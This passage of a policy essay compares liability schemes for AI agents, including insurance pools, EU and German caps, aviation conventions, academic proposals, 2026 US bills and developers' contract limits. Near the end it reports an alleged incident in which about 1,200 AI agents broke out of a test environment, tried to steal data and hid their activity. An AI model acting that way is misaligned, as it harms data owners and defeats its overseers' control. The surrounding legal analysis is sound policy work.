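Using several models reduces the problem. If the 1,000 members are split equally among four unrelated models, each with a 1% chance of failing, the expected loss is still €4 million a year, but a single failure costs €100 million instead of €400 million. A pool could encourage this by charging more to members that use the most popular model. But that model may be popular because it is the safest, and a pool should not push a clinic towards a worse one merely to spread its own risk. RAND also identifies a danger that using different models would not remove, which Hinton's summary calls "legal shock". A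 single court ruling could make a common practice unlawful and expose thousands of firms to claims at once.

Pools could limit losses by slowing the spread of faults. If an update reaches 10% of members on the first day and the others wait a week, a fault that appears quickly causes a loss of €40 million, and the 900 other members can help pay for it. A pool could make staged updates a condition of cover, much as a P&I club requires a ship to pass inspection. Staged updates would not help with a fault that stays dormant until every member has it, and they work only if the developer keeps the old version available while members wait.

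The money for what remains has to come from a much wider group than the businesses at risk. The 1,000 members would each have to pay €100,000 a year to build up €400 million in four years, which many of them could not afford. If a million businesses that use agents of any kind contributed, each would pay €100 a year. The oil funds similarly charge oil receivers in many countries, most of which will never see a spill. Because a levy of this kind does little to reward careful firms, the fund would need a right of recourse against a developer whose negligence caused the fault. No contract between the firms should be able to limit that right.

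Such a fund could still run short, as happened after the *Prestige* oil spill, and the order of payment would then matter. Suppose a shared fault causes €100 million of harm to injured patients and €500 million of lost income for businesses, and the fund holds €400 million. If the fund paid all claims in equal proportion, patients and businesses would each receive 67% of their losses. Under a rule like the Rome Convention's, with lost income treated as property damage, up to half of the fund would go to injuries first. The patients would then receive full compensation and the businesses 60% of their losses.

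## Proposed and existing liability schemes for AI

Legislators and scholars have combined some of these parts into liability schemes for AI. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) has most of them: strict liability, a cap, compulsory insurance and rules on recourse. The text was a request to the European Commission, because only the Commission can formally propose European Union laws. Parliament approved it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, but it never became law.

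### The European Parliament's capped scheme

The draft covers claims against operators of AI systems. A frontend operator benefits from a system's use and has some control over its risks. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. In the clinic example, the deployer would be the frontend operator. A developer that hosts its own model would probably be a backend operator, unless product liability law already covered it.

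Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable. They could defend themselves by citing force majeure (roughly, an extraordinary outside event) or the victim's own fault, but not by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The Commission would list the high-risk systems in an annex and review the list at least every six months.

An operator would pay at most €2 million for death or injury, and at most €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that causes a verifiable economic loss. Operators would have to insure up to these amounts. If the claims of several victims of the same operation together exceeded a cap, each victim would receive proportionally less. For example, if a high-risk system injured ten hospital patients at once and each had a loss of €500,000, their claims would total €5 million. Under the €2 million cap,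 each patient would receive €200,000.

Article 5 makes all the victims of one operation share the €2 million, a rule the drafters seem to have lost track of. In the preamble, they defend the low ceiling by saying that it concerns harm to a single person, whereas the ceiling in product liability law covers everyone injured by the same defect.

Systems outside the high-risk list, probably including the clinics' booking agent, would come under a milder rule. The operator would avoid liability if it proved that it had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates. This is close to the sea carrier's position under the Hague-Visby Rules. National law would set the amount of compensation, which in many countries means no cap. A careless operator of an ordinary system could therefore owe more than a careless operator of a high-risk one. Accepting a cap in exchange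 for not having to prove fault is reasonable for victims who could never have proved it, but bad for those who could.

No article lifts the cap for misconduct, so an operator that had ignored repeated warnings might still owe no more than €2 million for a death. Article 2 preserves claims under contract and under laws on product liability, consumer protection and a few other subjects. It does not list ordinary negligence, and it is unclear whether a victim could still sue in negligence for losses above the cap.

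The victim could claim the full amount due from any of the operators. The operator that paid could seek recourse from the others only after the victim had received everything owed under the draft. Each operator's share would depend on its degree of control over the risk, and if one could not pay, the others would cover its share. Control is a better guide to blame than revenue, but it is harder to measure, so the deployer and the developer would probably need a court to settle their shares.

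The preamble suggests temporary national compensation funds for disasters in which the damage far exceeds the caps, but does not specify who would finance them. The accompanying resolution rejects a publicly funded scheme at the European level.

### Europe drops the cap

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 instead kept fault as the basis of liability and concentrated on evidence. It would have let courts order firms to disclose documents about high-risk systems, and presume a breach of duty if a firm refused. The proposal had no strict liability and no cap. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn that claimants may now struggle to get these documents. The 2024 Product Liability Directive partly fills the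 gap with its own disclosure rules, but only for the people and kinds of harm it covers.

That directive also forbids contracts and national laws from limiting what a producer owes an injured person. The 1985 version let each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro). Germany set its cap at €85 million. If a defect in a medical device had injured 5,000 people, each with a loss of €50,000, their losses would have totaled €250 million, but each person would have recovered €17,000 under the German cap.

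This change is important for AI because the old limit applied to the situation that worries insurers most, in which the same fault appears in many copies of a product. For products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a developer whose faulty model injures thousands of people in the European Union will have no statutory ceiling on its liability. A small software company can still get some protection, because a manufacturer that builds the company's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek recourse from it. Such an agreement does not reduce what the victim receives, and it would suit the tool provider in the clinic example.

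### Germany's caps for driverless vehicles

Germany caps liability for one kind of AI system, automated vehicles. Under its Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle, usually the person or company that runs it at its own expense, is strictly liable for harm it causes on the road. For ordinary vehicles, the cap is €5 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property. When the legislature amended the Act in 2017 to allow automated driving, it doubled both caps for accidents that result from automated driving. In 2021 it extended the higher caps to driverless vehicles. If a commercial passenger vehicle injures more than eight of its paying passengers, the injury cap rises by €600,000 for each additional one.

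Suppose a driverless delivery van runs into a crowd and injures 30 pedestrians, whose losses average €500,000. Their claims total €15 million, so under the €10 million cap they recover an average of about €333,000 each without proving fault. They can recover the rest under the ordinary civil code if they prove the keeper was negligent, or under product law if they prove the van was defective. The keeper must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

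The German scheme is better designed than the Parliament's because its cap applies only to claims that require no proof of fault. It resembles the Montreal Convention's treatment of passengers, except that a German victim must prove negligence to recover more than the cap, whereas an airline must disprove negligence to avoid paying more.

The system relies on number plates, which lead the victim to the keeper and the insurer. AI agents have no equivalent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a public registry that would tie each AI system to an identified person or company. They argue that without a system of this kind, strict liability would discourage firms from using agents, because firms could neither manage nor insure the risk. That seems too pessimistic for the clinics, since they know which company runs their booking service. A registry would be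 more useful to the stranger in the Australian gym case, who had no way to find out whose agent had taken the place.

### Aircraft without pilots

Aviation lawyers are debating a related question, whether the Montreal Convention suits aircraft that fly without a pilot. Nothing in its wording requires one. It applies to international carriage "by aircraft" for payment and does not define an aircraft. (A separate treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, requires special permission to fly a pilotless aircraft over another state's territory.)

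An airline is liable for the first 151,880 SDR of an injured passenger's damages, whether a person or a program was flying. It can avoid paying anything above that amount by proving that neither it nor its "servants or agents" were negligent. A pilot is the airline's servant, so the airline is liable for a pilot's careless landing, but a program is not legally a servant or agent. An airline that had bought approved software and kept it up to date could therefore argue that neither it nor anyone working for it was negligent, even if the software had made the same mistake as the pilot.

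The airline could also try to prove that the software's developer was solely to blame. If it succeeded, the passenger would have to sue the developer under ordinary law, where damages would be uncapped but the passenger might have to prove a defect. The simplest fix would be a rule that treats a mistake by the flight software as an employee's mistake. A law on AI agents needs the same rule for deployers, who could otherwise reduce their liability by replacing staff with software.

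### Caps for catastrophes and for certified developers

In a 2024 paper, Trout defends caps as a way to keep AI insurable. The caps would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. These might be defined by a monetary threshold, a type of technical failure, a threat such as a biological weapon, or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer alone would be strictly liable to third parties for these events, up to the cap, and would have to carry insurance. It would have few defences beyond the claimant's own wrongdoing or failure to limit the damage.

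Much would depend on the threshold. The clinics' €400,000 loss is below it, so ordinary law would apply. But if the same model fault hit 1,000 businesses and the threshold was €100 million, each business would have a strict claim against the developer and none against its own deployer. A clinic's rights would therefore depend on how many others the same fault had harmed, which it could not know when it signed its contract. American nuclear law has a comparable threshold, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", above which operators give up certain defences. The regulator decided that even the Three Mile Island accident did not reach it.

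Trout also argues for compulsory insurance on grounds that do not depend on firms going bankrupt. The most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, and a premium would reflect the insurer's estimate instead of theirs. He expects insurers to pool their money for such large risks, and a pool has good reason to fund safety research because no competitor can benefit from it for free. He points to the American nuclear industry's own inspection body. When a utility's two top executives ignored its warnings, the body shared those warnings with the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal. Its inspectors could compare one working reactor with dozens of others, whereas insurers of advanced AI would have to judge dangers that have not yet led to a large claim.

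Kierans and colleagues propose a liability cap, of unspecified amount, as a reward for AI developers that thoroughly document their safety work. A federal body would certify which developers qualify. Kierans and colleagues model the scheme on the Price-Anderson Act, which they see as evidence that caps can encourage firms to adopt strict standards voluntarily. The comparison is loose because American nuclear reactors cannot operate without a licence, so their owners had to meet the standards with or without a cap.

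Certification also has a poor record as a guarantee of safety. The *Erika* had a class certificate when it broke up, and an AI model's certificate may be out of date after the next update. A workable version would certify a particular model for particular uses, and would withdraw the cap from a developer that hid a fault from the certifier. The European Parliament's draft gave certificates a smaller role. An operator that chose a certified system would be presumed to have chosen carefully, but the victim could try to rebut that presumption, so a certifier's mistake would do less damage.

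The same paper contains a stronger argument, which does not need a cap. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio receiver to pick up storm warnings, even though most tugs did not carry one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that courts could judge developers by the voluntary standards of NIST, the American standards agency, one of which calls for a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks. They go too far in concluding that many developers are already in breach of their duty. A court may treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care but does not have to, and the claimant must still show that the missing plan caused the harm.

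### Victims in other countries

Each of these schemes applies within a single legal system or a group of neighbouring countries, but the firms in an agent chain are often much further apart. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts can deal with the company, but it is unclear whether the American developer is liable too.

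Europe's nuclear treaties offer one way to compensate victims across borders. Under the Paris Convention and its supplement, the operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the state where the reactor stands adds €500 million, and the member states together contribute another €300 million. Even allied governments struggled to agree on whether a cautious country should pay for another's mistakes, and whether one with few or no reactors should pay at all. Another group of states had its own convention, and until the late 1980s victims in one group had no automatic claim for an accident in the other.

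Tran expects the same disputes over AI, made worse by competition between the United States and China. A government that treats its AI developers as strategic assets has little reason to make them compensate foreigners, and mistrust makes it hard for governments to agree on what counts as an incident. Tran therefore does not recommend a particular scheme. This reasoning is plausible, but rivals can still agree on liability treaties. The United States and China both belong to the Montreal Convention, since each wants its airlines to serve the other. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies set up a no-fault compensation programme for people in poorer countries injured by vaccines, partly because manufacturers feared lawsuits around the world. An AI treaty would need a similar shared interest, such as access to foreign markets, and that interest weakens when governments block each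 other's models.

### The American case for full developer liability

The 2026 debate in Washington has focused more on which AI firms should be liable, and for what, than on how much they should pay. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Their position leaves little room for a cap, since a capped developer is not fully liable for what it builds.

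Existing law seems poorly suited to harm caused by AI agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that courts have few precedents on who pays for an agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when no person meant the agent to break in. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that the law may hold nobody responsible if an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

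The administration has also started to demand disclosure. On 9 October, in response to a breach that Anthropic had disclosed, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and promised not to tolerate delay or inadequate repairs. It did not specify the penalties. It also did not offer firms that report promptly any protection from lawsuits, so a developer's lawyers might still advise it to reveal as little as possible.

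Others want to go further and make AI developers strictly liable. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to do so at a Senate hearing on 30 September, although he also thought ordinary state tort law was flexible enough to deal with many cases. Senator Josh Hawley told the hearing that when an agent shuts down a hospital or a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports.

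The case against caps is that a developer decides when a model is safe enough to release and earns money from every copy, while outsiders have no say and get no discount. A cap makes a difference only when losses are very large, which is when the public most needs the developer to be careful. Firms can insure up to a fixed amount and still owe the rest, as European airlines do for damage on the ground. This answers the usual defense of caps, that firms cannot insure against unlimited losses.

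Full developer liability also has a weakness if it exempts everyone else. Trout cites research which finds that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that operators can do less to prevent it as systems become more autonomous. That may be true of a model that breaks out of a test, but it is less true of the clinics' agent, whose deployer could have limited cancellations with a single setting.

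### Bills in Congress and a lawsuit in California

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the main terms. An operator would be liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knows, or should know, that its agent is capable of hacking and fails to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

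The words "should know" are a clear improvement on the shipping conventions, under which a party can keep its cap by avoiding knowledge. A developer could not defend itself by saying it had never tested whether its model could hack. The bill covers only hacking, so it fits an incident like the Medicare breach but would not help the clinics, whose agent had permission to change the diary.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Of the American proposals, it would most help an outsider such as the patient, because she would not have to show what the developer did wrong. Whether she could claim a day's lost wages would depend on how the final text defined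 harm.

Two other proposals overlap with these. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products so that victims could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would override state frameworks for regulating AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). If such a law also displaced state negligence claims, it could leave some victims with no claim at all, as happened to Tsui Yuan Tseng under the Warsaw Convention.

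Anthropic's draft bill refers to harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. These thresholds govern when officials may block a model and do not cap the damages a developer owes.

Without waiting for Congress to act, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a series of alleged cyberattacks by the company's agents and models, according to Blycha and colleagues. One was the Hugging Face incident in July, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data and hide their activity. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

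The case could establish what precautions courts expect a developer to take during testing, when there is no deployer to share the blame. It may do less to settle who compensates private victims, because the state is the claimant. The allegation about public statements is also a warning to other developers that courts may hold their safety promises against them, as the French courts did with Total's inspection policy.

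### Caps in developers' own contracts

While legislators debate, developers have capped their liability by contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms limited each side's liability, with some exceptions, to twelve months' fees, and excluded losses such as lost profits and data.

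Contract terms can severely limit recourse. The clinics pay €80,000 a year for their booking service, of which the model developer receives €16,000. If the agent builder buys the model only for this service, on terms like Anthropic's, it can recover at most €16,000 from the developer, or 4% of the €400,000 loss. The road convention's revenue rule would have made the developer pay €80,000. The builder might not recover even the €16,000, because the developer could argue that a wiped diary is lost data.

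These caps do not bind people who never agreed to them. The House of Lords applied the same principle when it refused to let a stevedore, who was not a party to the shipping contract, benefit from the shipping line's cap. The patient can therefore sue the developer for her whole loss if the law gives her a claim. The *Kirby* decision is unlikely to change this in the United States because the patient, unlike Kirby, did not choose a middleman.

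Developers' contracts also often require business customers to reimburse them for claims that arise from the customer's use of the model, which protects developers even when an outsider wins a claim against them. If a court orders the developer to pay an injured patient €50,000 and the builder has promised uncapped reimbursement, the developer can recover the whole sum from the builder. The builder's own claim against the developer is still limited to €16,000. The contracts can thus move the cost of a model's fault to a smaller firm that could not have corrected it.

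European lawmakers have protected victims from contract terms that limit liability, but have done less for developers' business customers. The Parliament's 2020 draft would have voided any agreement that limited a victim's rights against an operator, and the 2024 directive does the same for claims against producers. Neither stops a large developer from limiting what its business customers can recover for their own losses. The Hague Rules protected cargo owners from similar limits a century ago by setting a minimum liability that no carrier's contract could reduce.

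The table compares the schemes. For the American bills, "none reported" means that published accounts mention no such term.

| Scheme | Who pays | Fault or strict | Cap | How the cap is lost | Insurance | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament draft, 2020 (high-risk systems) | Operators, jointly | Strict | €2 million for death or injury, €1 million for property | No provision | Compulsory | Covered, but victims of one operation share the cap |
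| AI Liability Directive, 2022 (withdrawn) | The party at fault | Fault, with help on evidence | None | Not applicable | Not required | Covered |
| Product Liability Directive, 2024 | Manufacturers and some other suppliers | Strict, for defects | None | Not applicable | Not required | Individuals only, and not for purely financial loss |
| German Road Traffic Act (automated driving) | The vehicle's keeper | Strict | Usually €10 million for deaths and injuries, €2 million for property | Proof of negligence, under the civil code | Compulsory | Covered, with a direct claim on the insurer |
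| Trout | The developer alone | Strict | Well above the developer's assets | Not specified | Compulsory | Covered, for critical events only |
| Kierans and colleagues | Developers | Mainly fault | For certified developers, amount not specified | Loss of certification | Cheaper if certified | No special rule |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators | Fault | None reported | Not applicable | None reported | Covered, for hacking only |
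| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Strict | None reported | Not applicable | None reported | Could sue developers more easily |
| Developers' contract terms | The developer, to its customer | Depends on the contract | Often twelve months' fees | Depends on the contract and local law | Not required | Not bound by the cap |
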